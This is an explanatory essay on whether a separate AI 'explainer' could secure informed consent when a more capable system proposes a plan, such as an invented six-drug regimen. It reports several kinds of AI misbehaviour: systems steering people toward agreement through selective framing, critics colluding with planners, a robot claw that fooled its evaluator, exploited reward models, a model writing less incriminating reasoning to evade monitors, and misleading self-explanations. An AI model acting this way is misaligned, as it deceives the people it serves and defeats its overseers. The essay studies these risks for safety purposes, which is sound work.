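# Independent AI explainers between a powerful AI and a consenting person

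## Why put a second AI between a capable system and the person who must consent?

An independent AI explainer is an AI model that tells a person what a more capable AI system plans to do, so that the person can decide whether to agree. The idea belongs to AI safety and takes its standard from medical ethics, which requires doctors to get a patient's informed consent before they treat her. It applies where one system, the *capable system*, has made a plan and knows much more about it than the person it affects. That person can ask the capable system to explain its own plan, which is called a *self-explanation*. The proposal is to give this job to a separate model, the *explainer*. The explainer may be weaker than the capable system or trained differently, but it does not take instructions from that system.

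### What informed consent requires

Informed consent came to dominate medical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which patients trusted that the doctor knew best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another person doing something to her, under a certain description of what that person will do. A patient agrees to an operation as somebody has described it to her, and if the description leaves out something she would have cared about, it is unclear what she has agreed to.

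The reference entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) lists five elements that the bioethics literature often uses: disclosure (the patient receives the relevant information), comprehension (she understands it), voluntariness (nobody else controls her decision), competence (she can understand and decide) and the act of consenting itself. Doctors have tended to reduce these to disclosure. When the polling firm Louis Harris and Associates asked American physicians in 1982 what informed consent meant to them, only 26 per cent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and in answer to a related question only 9 per cent mentioned her making a choice or stating a preference.

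Beauchamp and Faden also separate two senses of the term. In the institutional sense, a consent is valid if it follows the rules of the hospital or the law, whatever those happen to be. In the other sense it is an autonomous authorization: the patient, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others, intentionally authorizes somebody to do something. A signed form can satisfy the hospital and still fail as an authorization. An explainer could plainly help a hospital collect signatures, but the harder matter is whether it can help a person to authorize a plan in the autonomous sense. For that, Beauchamp and Faden require that she understand the material information and that no outside influences "engineer the outcome". (Some philosophers dispute whether she must actually understand, or need only have had a fair chance to.)

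*Material information* means the facts about a plan that could change whether a person agrees to it. Disclosure has to be limited to these facts because nobody can take in every fact about a treatment, and most would make no difference to the patient's decision. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts have used three standards to decide which facts are material: what professionals in the field customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and what this particular patient would find pertinent given her own values, however unusual.

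The UK Supreme Court rejected the professional standard in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and drew on both of the others. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient would. The judges refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because a small risk may matter a great deal depending on how it would affect the patient's life, how much she wants the benefit and what the alternatives are. They also held that doctors do not fulfil their duty by bombarding a patient with technical information she cannot understand.

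### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a capable system has designed a six-drug regimen for a seriously ill patient. No doctor could have derived the combination. Of the patients who take it, 90 per cent are alive after five years, and 1 in 50 suffers lasting memory loss. Both figures are correct, but the patient cannot check them. A second model explains the regimen to her, and she must accept or refuse it.

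The memory risk is material on any reading of the *Montgomery* test. It might decide the matter for a woman who lives alone and depends on her memory for her work, while another woman might accept a risk five times as large for the same chance of living. If the capable system also considered a milder version of the regimen, with a somewhat lower chance of survival but no risk to memory, that option is probably material too, because the duty of disclosure set out by the court covers reasonable alternatives and variants.

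### How the difficulty arises

The patient cannot work out what six drugs will do to her in combination. Patients have always relied on people who know more medicine than they do, but they have also had other sources of information. The judges in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* pointed out that patients can look up symptoms and side effects on the internet, ask a support group or read the leaflet in the packet, and concluded that the law should stop treating them as wholly dependent on what the doctor tells them. None of those sources can help her with a regimen that no doctor could derive, so she is again dependent in the way the court thought patients no longer were.

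Ignorance alone does not prevent informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists generally accept that a person can give informed consent to a drug whose side effects nobody has yet discovered. The researchers do not know about those effects either, and they can tell her so. In the invented case, only one party knows about the memory loss, and that party is also the other's only source of information about the plan.

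That would be harmless if the source had no stake in the answer. But if developers trained the capable system partly on how often people adopt its plans, its account of the regimen comes from a source with a stake in getting a yes. *Montgomery* shows that even a well-meaning source who prefers one answer may withhold information. Dr McLellan was treating a diabetic woman whose baby faced a 9 to 10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, an obstetric emergency during vaginal delivery. She did not mention this material risk. Her policy was to withhold it because most women who heard of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests.

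The case also shows that a person's decision can depend on which true figure she hears. The lower courts had concentrated on the chance of grave injury to the baby, which was small (about 1 in 500 for one kind of nerve injury, and much less for anything worse). The Supreme Court looked at the chance of the emergency itself, which was nearly 1 in 10, and the emergency was dangerous for the mother as well. A doctor who quoted only the 1 in 500 figure would have been telling the truth, but her patient would very likely have agreed to something she would otherwise have refused.

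An AI system can make such selections on a larger scale. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) argues that a conversational agent could draw on an almost unlimited pool of information and cherry-pick points that nobody could check during the conversation. That is a prediction, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers some experimental support. That paper suggests that AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders comes from the volume of information it delivers in each conversation. It adds that this could leave people better informed, and that it is an open question who, if anyone, makes sure the information is true.

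Even if everything the capable system said were true, it could still mislead the patient. It could describe the survival data at length, refer to the memory loss as "a neurological effect in a small minority of patients" and omit the milder version. Medical ethics already condemns misleading patients with true statements, as when a doctor states a grim prognosis in Latin to keep the patient hopeful, but someone has to notice. In *Montgomery*, other obstetricians knew about shoulder dystocia. One of them gave expert evidence on what women would do if doctors warned them, but nobody could give that evidence about the six drugs.

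### Good intentions and their limits

In *Consent across power differentials* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Kumar argues that a difficult part of the problem would remain even if a capable system cared only about the patient's good. He asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom they have a great deal of control, since the stronger party can manipulate any indicator of those wishes, even inadvertently. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings, where the "setting" may be no more than the babysitter's own manner. The babysitter may love the child and want it to choose freely, but it is hard to say in what sense the child chooses when the babysitter has already picked the circumstances and knows what follows from each.

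The patient is in much the same position with a system that can predict her. Suppose it can foresee that she will accept the regimen after one accurate account and refuse it after another. It has to give her some account, and whichever it gives, it in effect chooses her answer. Her "yes" is then weak evidence of what she wants.

Kumar thinks the only true solution may be to remove the difference in power, as far as possible, and decide jointly. He also thinks that informing someone once and then asking her to agree is too simple a model, because respecting her includes leaving her room to change her mind when she realises something she could not have anticipated. The patient on the regimen, for example, may learn only in the second month what a lapse of memory is like.

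A commenter on the post argues nearly the opposite. On this view, consent assumes that I am the best available judge of my own well-being, and if a superintelligence really had my interests at heart, I would want it to steer me away from dangers too complex for me to make an informed decision about. The objection has some merit, but it conflates two kinds of judgment that the court in *Montgomery* was careful to separate. Identifying the risks of a treatment takes expertise, and the capable system may have far more of it than anyone else. Which of those risks a patient is willing to run is not a medical question. Pharmacology can't settle how much memory five years of life is worth to her, and as long as she can understand the trade, there is a strong case for putting it to her.

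Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that the person can always understand what she is asked to consent to. He imagines humans who serve ants and try to do what the ants would want, by the ants' own concepts. In one of his fictional memoirs, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters to have more to kill. The ants would be horrified if they could grasp the concept of an anteater farm, but they can't. In another memoir, the humans may only inform the ants and never act for them. They manage to convey where food and predators are but can't explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In a later one, a council of humans stops asking the ants and tries to work out what they would want if they could understand, which causes a good deal of controversy among its members.

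If superintelligent AI were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants, even an honest explainer would be of little use, because the listener would lack the concepts needed to follow the explanation. Conitzer allows that many researchers may have a more modest kind of AI in mind. AI might end up only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still give useful input with effort and help, but he finds it hard to be confident of that. He thinks it more realistic that AI will be vastly superior in some respects while its general understanding stays inferior in others.

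The six-drug regimen fits that last description. Nobody can follow the reasoning behind it, but the patient knows what it means to be alive in five years and what it would mean to lose her memory. An explainer can help in cases like this, where the person can understand a plan's consequences but not the reasoning that produced it. It can't explain plans whose consequences are as foreign to us as the anteater farm was to the ants.

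### What a separate explainer would change

Warning people that the system has an interest in their agreement would be simpler, but the evidence for warnings is discouraging so far. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two randomized studies, with 2,012 participants and five leading language models, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored products, mostly without the shoppers noticing. When participants saw an explicit notice about the promotion, the persuasion rate was 5.7 percentage points lower, at 55.5 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shopping is very different from cancer treatment, and patients may be more wary. Even so, a warning may do little for them, because it gives them a reason to be suspicious without telling them what is missing from the system's account.

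An explainer would use the plan, and any evidence it can get about the plan, to tell the patient what the regimen does, including the 1-in-50 risk and any milder version that the capable system did not choose. She could ask it questions. The capable system would still have far more knowledge than she does, so the difference in power that worries Kumar would remain. But the system that designed the regimen would no longer describe it to her, so it could not determine her answer through its choice of wording.

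The arrangement may not work, for several reasons. The most obvious is that the explainer may not understand the plan. If no doctor could derive the regimen, a model weaker than the capable system may not be able to either. It might miss the memory loss, or it might just reword the capable system's own summary in plainer English, in which case the patient still gets the system's account of its own plan.

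The explainer may also be less independent than it looks. An explainer is *independent* to the degree that its errors, aims and information do not come from the capable system. Two models from one company, trained on much the same data, could overlook the same side effect. And if training rewards both models when patients accept, they could learn to mislead patients together, whether or not they have anything like an agreement.

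The remaining doubt would apply even to an explainer that understood everything and was independent of the capable system. It would also have to choose its words, their order and what to leave out. These choices, known as *framing*, can change a decision even when every statement is true. An explainer that can make the regimen clear to this particular patient probably also has a fair idea of how she will respond to different versions, which puts it in the same position as Kumar's babysitter.

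## What forms of explainer have been proposed?

Most existing designs come from work on related problems, such as supervising powerful AI or showing users of planning software why they can't have everything they asked for. Each design puts a component between a system with a plan and a person who has to judge that plan. Four facts about the component bear on the doubts raised so far: what it reads, how its developers train it, what they reward it for and whom it answers to. What it reads matters most for the patient with the six-drug regimen, because an explainer can't report what it can't detect. The other three largely determine whether it shares the capable system's mistakes or its incentive to get the person's consent.

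### Separate roles for planning and criticism

Eric Drexler, of the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes an "open agency" as an alternative to a single opaque AI that both plans and acts. People give a goal to several different generative models, which return a range of plans. Other models critique and compare the plans to help people choose one. Task agents then carry it out in small steps, with a schedule and a budget, while further models monitor the results and guide revisions.

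This would help the patient because she would no longer depend on one system to mention the milder version of the regimen. If several models draw up treatments for her, one of them may propose it, and a critic can compare the two versions.

Drexler also expects plans to be readable, because other components have to act on them, and he regards a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. But a readable plan may reveal very little. The six-drug plan would list drug names, doses and dates, and any pharmacist could follow it without learning anything about memory loss. The critic has to predict what the plan will do, which takes knowledge that the plan doesn't contain. Drexler allows for critics with that knowledge, stressing that he is dividing up roles and that very capable models could fill any of them.

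Drexler says little about how to train the critics, but he mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer, as a way to fit models to roles like these. That would be an *approval reward*, a training signal that rewards a model when people like or accept what it says. A critic trained on it could learn to sound perceptive without being perceptive. The scheme also needs critics that don't collude with the planners, and Drexler has set out conditions for this elsewhere.

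### Supervising an AI delegate

Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, are concerned with AI systems that make decisions on a person's behalf when she asks them to, and that have no lasting goals outside the tasks she gives them. They prefer such delegates to an AI that serves her ideal preferences. An AI of that sort might conclude that it understood her better than she did, and then hide information from her or disobey her. (The commenter on Kumar's post wanted a superintelligence to do something rather like this.)

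Tallinn and Ngo's proposal for keeping delegates trustworthy starts with the users. People would report omissions and inconsistencies in what an AI told them, or occasions when it acted without instructions, and developers would use the reports to train later versions. Tallinn and Ngo don't think this can work indefinitely, because people find it harder to evaluate an AI as it becomes more capable. Chess experts already struggle to tell a program's blunders from its brilliant moves. The AI might also learn to fool its evaluators. In one experiment, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and it learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if the claw had grasped the ball.

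Tallinn and Ngo turn to AI for help with supervision, either as a tool or as a second delegate. One such tool is a *reward model*, which learns to imitate human evaluations and can then score far more behaviour than people have time to look at. Early experiments needed surprisingly little human data, but when people stopped supplying new evaluations, the AI systems in training eventually found undesirable behaviour that the reward model still scored highly. Tallinn and Ngo also discuss interpretability tools, which examine a neural network's internal workings to explain how it decides. When they wrote, these tools were still far from identifying deception in a sophisticated model. They call the use of a second delegate *recursive supervision*, and their main example is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite conclusions before a human judge.

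An explainer that converses with a patient and decides what to tell her looks much more like a delegate than a tool, so somebody will have to supervise it too. I doubt her own evaluations would be enough. She can say right away whether the explanation was clear and kind, but she can't report that it left out the risk of memory loss until her memory starts to fail.

The explainer also might not answer only to her. Tallinn and Ngo point out that a developer will want an AI to obey its user only within the developer's terms and conditions, and a government will want it to obey only within the law. A hospital that supplied the explainer would presumably have its own conditions.

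### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a model that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Bengio launched LawZero the same year, a non-profit organisation that is now developing the model. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. He suggests using it as a guardrail, to assess whether an action proposed by another, untrusted AI is likely to cause harm.

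*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account of the design. The design centres on a *Predictor*, which takes a statement *y* and some context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. This estimate is meant to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability you get by starting from fixed prior beliefs and updating them correctly on a fixed body of data.

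Developers must first label each item in the data as either an observed fact or something that somebody said. When the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, developers record only that the society said so, and the Predictor has to work out separately how likely the claim is. A manufacturer's assurance that a drug is safe would presumably get the same treatment. The labeling is meant to stop the Predictor from repeating what people say or picking up their motives.

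The Predictor's reward depends only on how closely its answers match the posterior. The design rules out any training signal based on what happens after people receive an answer. It also bars developers from choosing between two saved versions of the Predictor based on which did better in use. If developers followed these rules, training would give the Predictor no incentive to influence whether the patient consents.

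To use the Predictor as a guardrail, designers name a harmful event and set a threshold. The system estimates the log-odds of the harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if it raises them by at least the threshold. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't. Suppose the patient's chance of lasting memory loss is 1 in 1,000 without the regimen and 1 in 50 with it. The regimen raises her log-odds by about 3.0, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would block it.

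That would not help a woman who would gladly take the risk to live. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, and say that settings where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. A seriously ill patient is in such a setting. The designers also have to decide in advance what counts as harm, but in her case that is partly her decision.

Letting her question the Predictor directly would be better for consent. She could ask how likely she is to lose her memory on these six drugs, and how likely on the milder version. But the Predictor only answers the questions it gets, so someone has to think of asking about memory. The design has a component called the "Explainer", but it isn't an explainer in the sense used here, since it doesn't decide what this patient needs to hear. It suggests intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, much as a sketch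 of a proof helps a mathematician judge a conjecture. The system can show these statements to users, but they exist to improve the prediction, and Bengio and colleagues describe the component as "not an independent source of truth".

The paper's central result bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor with hidden goals. It groups possible Predictors by training error. In each group, some share would be dangerous before any training, and training might increase that share. The probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is then at most *C* × *R*, where *R* is the largest initial share in any group and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 10, the probability would be at most 1 in 100,000. The proof takes a few lines, assuming *C* is finite. Whether both numbers are small is much harder to determine.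 The case for thinking they are is that serious deception needs many coordinated errors and training never rewards the coordination.

This seems plausible for elaborate plots, but the patient's problem may be a single missed side effect, which requires no coordination. Bengio and colleagues exclude from the argument honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as the safety of larger agentic systems built around the Predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one guardrail among several for similar reasons. For example, before an agent installed a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and independent verification and operational controls would supplement its estimate.

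Scientist AI is still a design, supported by a formal argument. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but does not give a finished algorithm. When Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero in September 2026, LawZero (2026) still described the system as "being developed". According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the organisation says its non-profit structure insulates it from market and government pressures. It now has two governments among its main backers, which may limit its independence, but far less than answering to the company whose model it would be checking.

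### Explainers for automated planners

Automated planning is an older and narrower branch of AI. A program called a planner searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a set of goals, given a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Often the planner can't achieve all the goals, and the user wants to know why.

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, put language models between the user and such a planner. In their running example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening, so she can do only one of them. Dinner and the match form a *minimal unsolvable subset*, a set of goals that no plan can achieve together but that becomes achievable if any one of them is dropped. A *minimal correction set* is a set of goals whose removal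 makes the rest achievable, with nothing removed unnecessarily. Here there are two, one containing only dinner and the other only the match.

Suppose the current plan includes the match, and the parent types, "How can I find time to cook dinner?" The system handles the question as follows:

1. A language model, the question translator, classifies it as a "how" question about the goal of cooking dinner. If the parent had mentioned a goal that the system didn't know, another model would first have turned it into a logical formula. "Never bring kids shopping", for instance, becomes a rule that the children are at no time at the store.
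2. A conventional algorithm, with no language model involved, looks through the correction sets. Giving up dinner is no use to someone who wants to cook it, so the algorithm returns the set that contains the match.
3. A language model, the explanation translator, receives this result along with the original question and replies that she would need to cancel the match.

The interface also shows the user its interpretation of her question before answering, so she can catch a mistake in the first step. The team reviewed 100 questions by hand and found that the question translator had classified 91 correctly. They did not measure whether the explanation translator's answers, which are what the user reads, were correct, because they considered summarised explanations too difficult to assess within that study. All the language models were copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions, so they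 may well make the same mistakes.

Fouilhé and colleagues tried the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts among them. Each goal was worth a number of points. Sixty-six participants used the language models, while the other 65 chose from a fixed list of questions and got answers from templates. The average scores were 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27, which is no significant difference. Yet the participants with language models rated their explanations as significantly more helpful. If developers had trained the explainer on those ratings, they would have been paying for something that made little measurable difference to people's decisions. (Participants who asked the language models more questions did tend to score higher, but they may simply have been trying harder.)

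Neither the planner nor the language models in the study had access to the point value of each goal, and this detail is worth copying. They could show a participant what she would have to give up, but could not steer her towards the best total. An explainer for the patient could likewise report what she would have to give up with each treatment without putting a value on her memory.

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a separate explainer module for robots. Its example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and takes radiation readings. A logic-based agent makes the rover's main decisions. It turns sensor data into explicit beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses them to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. The explainer module stores the sensor data, the beliefs and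 the reason each plan started.

If an operator asks why the rover went to waypoint C instead of B, the module can look up the reason and report that the agent believed there was an obstacle on the way to B and has a rule against collisions. It could also show the operator a picture of the supposed obstacle. An inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The module then gives the agent that instruction as a dry run, finds which rule blocks it, and reports that X is too close to a drum of waste. A patient could use the same facility to ask what the capable system would recommend if she ruled out any risk to her memory.

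The paper presents a design and worked examples, but no working rover. The module is much less independent than its separate box in the diagram suggests, because it relies on the agent's own records and uses the agent's own reasoning for its dry runs. If the vision software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the module will report an obstacle. Only the picture in the answer would let the operator discover the error.

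### What can anyone check?

Explainers for planners start from a formal planning task. Anyone who has that task can recompute the conflicts and check the sentence about the match against the set that the algorithm returned. This check can reveal a mistranslation, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is true of the world, because the formal description of the afternoon may be wrong.

Other explainers work from free text or a model's internal states, which don't allow such a comparison. When Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it said that a smaller model would condense their longer chains of reasoning for users. The summaries are easier to read, but users who see only a summary can't tell what it omits. Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed having one model reason and another present the results. The research problem *Eliciting latent knowledge* involves a "reporter" that would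 translate what a model internally represents into answers.

Scientist AI lies somewhere in between. Its intermediate statements are in plain language and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities, but nobody can calculate the true posterior to check an answer. The six-drug regimen is, if anything, harder, because there is no formal description of the patient's body from which her memory loss follows. An explainer therefore can't translate a proof of the loss, and would have to predict it or find evidence of it in the capable system.

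| Design | What it reads | How developers train it | What they reward | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critics in an open agency (Drexler) | Written plans from several models | Left open; perhaps human feedback | Left open; raters' approval if they use human feedback | The people choosing a plan |
| Reward model (Tallinn and Ngo) | Another AI's behaviour | On human evaluations | Agreement with those evaluations | The developers who use its scores |
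| Supervising delegate (Tallinn and Ngo) | Another AI's behaviour or arguments | Depends on the scheme | In debate, convincing a human judge | Its user, within limits set by developer and law |
| Scientist AI's Predictor (Bengio and colleagues) | Observed facts and attributed claims | To approximate the Bayesian posterior | Accuracy against that target, never the effects of its answers | LawZero, or whoever deploys it |
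| Language models around a planner (Fouilhé and colleagues) | The user's question and the computed conflicts | Instructions and examples given to an existing model | Nothing further | The user |
| Explainer module for a rover (Luckcuck and colleagues) | Sensor data, beliefs and the reasons for each plan | No training specified | No reward specified | Operators and safety inspectors |

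## Can an outside or weaker model tell what a capable system's plan will do?

An explainer might find out why the capable system chose the six-drug regimen and what the regimen will do to the patient. The patient mainly needs to know the effects, because she will have to live with them. The system's reasons matter to her chiefly as evidence of those effects. For example, if the explainer learned that the system dropped a seventh drug because it damages memory, the explainer would have good reason to check what the other six do to memory.

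An explainer can report a capable system's reasons accurately and still misinform the patient about the plan's effects. For example, the system might choose the drugs partly because it wrongly predicted that they wouldn't harm memory. Researchers have mostly tested whether explanations capture a model's reasons, though work on chess comes closer to testing whether they convey a plan's effects.

### What the explainer can read

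At minimum, an explainer gets the text of the plan, which may reveal little about what the drugs will do, as with the readable plans in Drexler's scheme. The text also won't show which alternatives the system rejected, unless the developers require the system to list them.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning could be far more useful to an explainer than the plan. If the capable system wrote that two of the drugs together damage memory, the explainer could report the risk even if it couldn't have worked it out itself. But a model may not write down everything that influences its answer, and the newest models may be writing down less.

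OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, but still concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

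Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a related worry about looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told the magazine they were less concerned about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could not read a model's reasoning steps at all.

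The deepest level of access is to a model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes while turning an input into an output. They can contain information that the model never puts into words. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from the activations of a program that had learned by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. An explainer with access to activations might detect that the capable system encodes information about a risk to memory, even if neither the plan nor the written reasoning mentions one. It would still have to establish whether that information affected the decision, which has proved difficult.

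### Measuring whether a self-explanation is faithful

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what drives a system's choice. Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The team then picks a second patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, such as age and blood pressure. Another model, the predictor, guesses the first model's answer about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The team compares both guesses with the first model's actual answer.

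Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers, and the team averaged the results over five predictors.

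Their measure is called *normalized simulatability gain*. If *a*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ is their accuracy with it, then

gain = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀).

Suppose the predictors get 70 cases in 100 right without the explanation and 79 with it. The explanation reduces their mistakes from 30 to 21, so the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.30. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

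All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average gain was highest on the diabetes questions (42.8 per cent) and lowest on the moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent). Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models, so a more capable system won't necessarily explain itself more faithfully. Even flawless explanations could not have produced a gain of 100 per cent, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the estimated ceiling was 77.8 per cent and the measured gain was 35.6 per cent.

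Explanations can help on average even when some of them are very bad. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model and between 5.8 and 8.8 per cent for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the team swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 went against that principle and swerved, killing the four men.

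Anyone who read that explanation would have gotten a clear but false idea of how the model decides. The patient would run this kind of risk if the capable system explained its own regimen, even if its training had never rewarded it for misleading her.

### Could an outside model explain it as well?

*Privileged access* is a model's advantage over an outside model in explaining itself when both have the same evidence. If models have a lot of it, an explainer that replaces the capable system's own account will lose information about the system's reasons.

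Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question, then measuring the gain again. The table shows the average for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from an outside model's explanation | Advantage of the model's own (percentage points) |
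|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is statistically significant in every model family, and it held even when the outside model was the stronger of the two. Some of it may come from the model's access to its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models, which don't write one, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

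The outside explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain from the models' own explanations. On these figures, a patient who relied on an outside explainer would lose rather little.

However, the swap made the outside model's task easy, because it only had to explain an answer it had also given, and two models that agree on a diagnosis probably often agree for similar reasons. The experiment doesn't measure how well a model can explain a decision it would not have made, and no weaker model would have produced the six-drug regimen.

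### Explainers trained on another model's activations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, gave outside models deeper access. They took Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, as the target and trained several models, including a copy of the target, to describe what its activations represent.

Their main task used *features*, which are directions in the space of activations that tend to respond to one kind of input. If a feature is active on the words "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description would be "city names". The explainer received the feature in place of a word and had to describe it. An AI judge compared its description with a reference description. The team also tested the explainers on full activations, which the explainers had not seen in training, and scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text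 the activation would be strong.

| Explainer for Llama-3.1-8B | Features (score out of 100) | Full activations (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrained copy | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, same size, other family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, much larger | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 |
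| Looking up the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, but it did worse than the copy on both tasks. On full activations, both it and Qwen3-8B did worse than looking up the most similar feature in the training data. Llama-3.1-70B made up much of the shortfall when the team first trained a component to convert the target's activations into something like its own.

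Llama-3-8B, however, matched the copy although it is a different model. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer's performance depends on how similar its activations are to the target's. If so, a closely related model would be best at interpreting the capable system's activations, and an explainer chosen for its independence would interpret them less well.

The gap was larger for questions about behaviour. Researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, and the explainer had to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer would change without it. Before special training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 8.9 per cent of the time. After training it reached 83.4 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B with the same training reached 58.1 per cent. This suggests that a model's ordinary account of itself can omit things it can be trained to report.

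### Evidence against privileged access

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage over a much wider range of behaviour and did not find it. They built a system that reads a model's replies to real users' prompts, picks out something odd and edits the prompt to discover the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. The code had two parameters named "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently caused it.

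The team ran thousands of such experiments to get questions with known answers about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 23,944 examples of Qwen's behaviour, then trained separate copies of both models on Llama's behaviour. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour predicted it as well as the other model predicted its own. All four trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no such training and saw only the transcript.

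Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether reading activations helps an outside model make predictions. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a proposed edit and one of three tools for interpreting the target's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. One tool turns activations into written descriptions, which usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. An explainer checking the regimen might similarly find "memory" and "dose" among the capable system's activations and still not know whether the system had lowered a dose to protect memory.

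*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) questions a different set of experiments, which earlier researchers took as a sign that a model could monitor its own internal states. Those researchers had sorted texts into two groups according to the model's activations, and found that the model could learn to predict the grouping from examples. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier did as well or better using only the words of the text and none of the model's later processing. When they made the grouping unrelated to what the texts meant, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always guessing the more common group.

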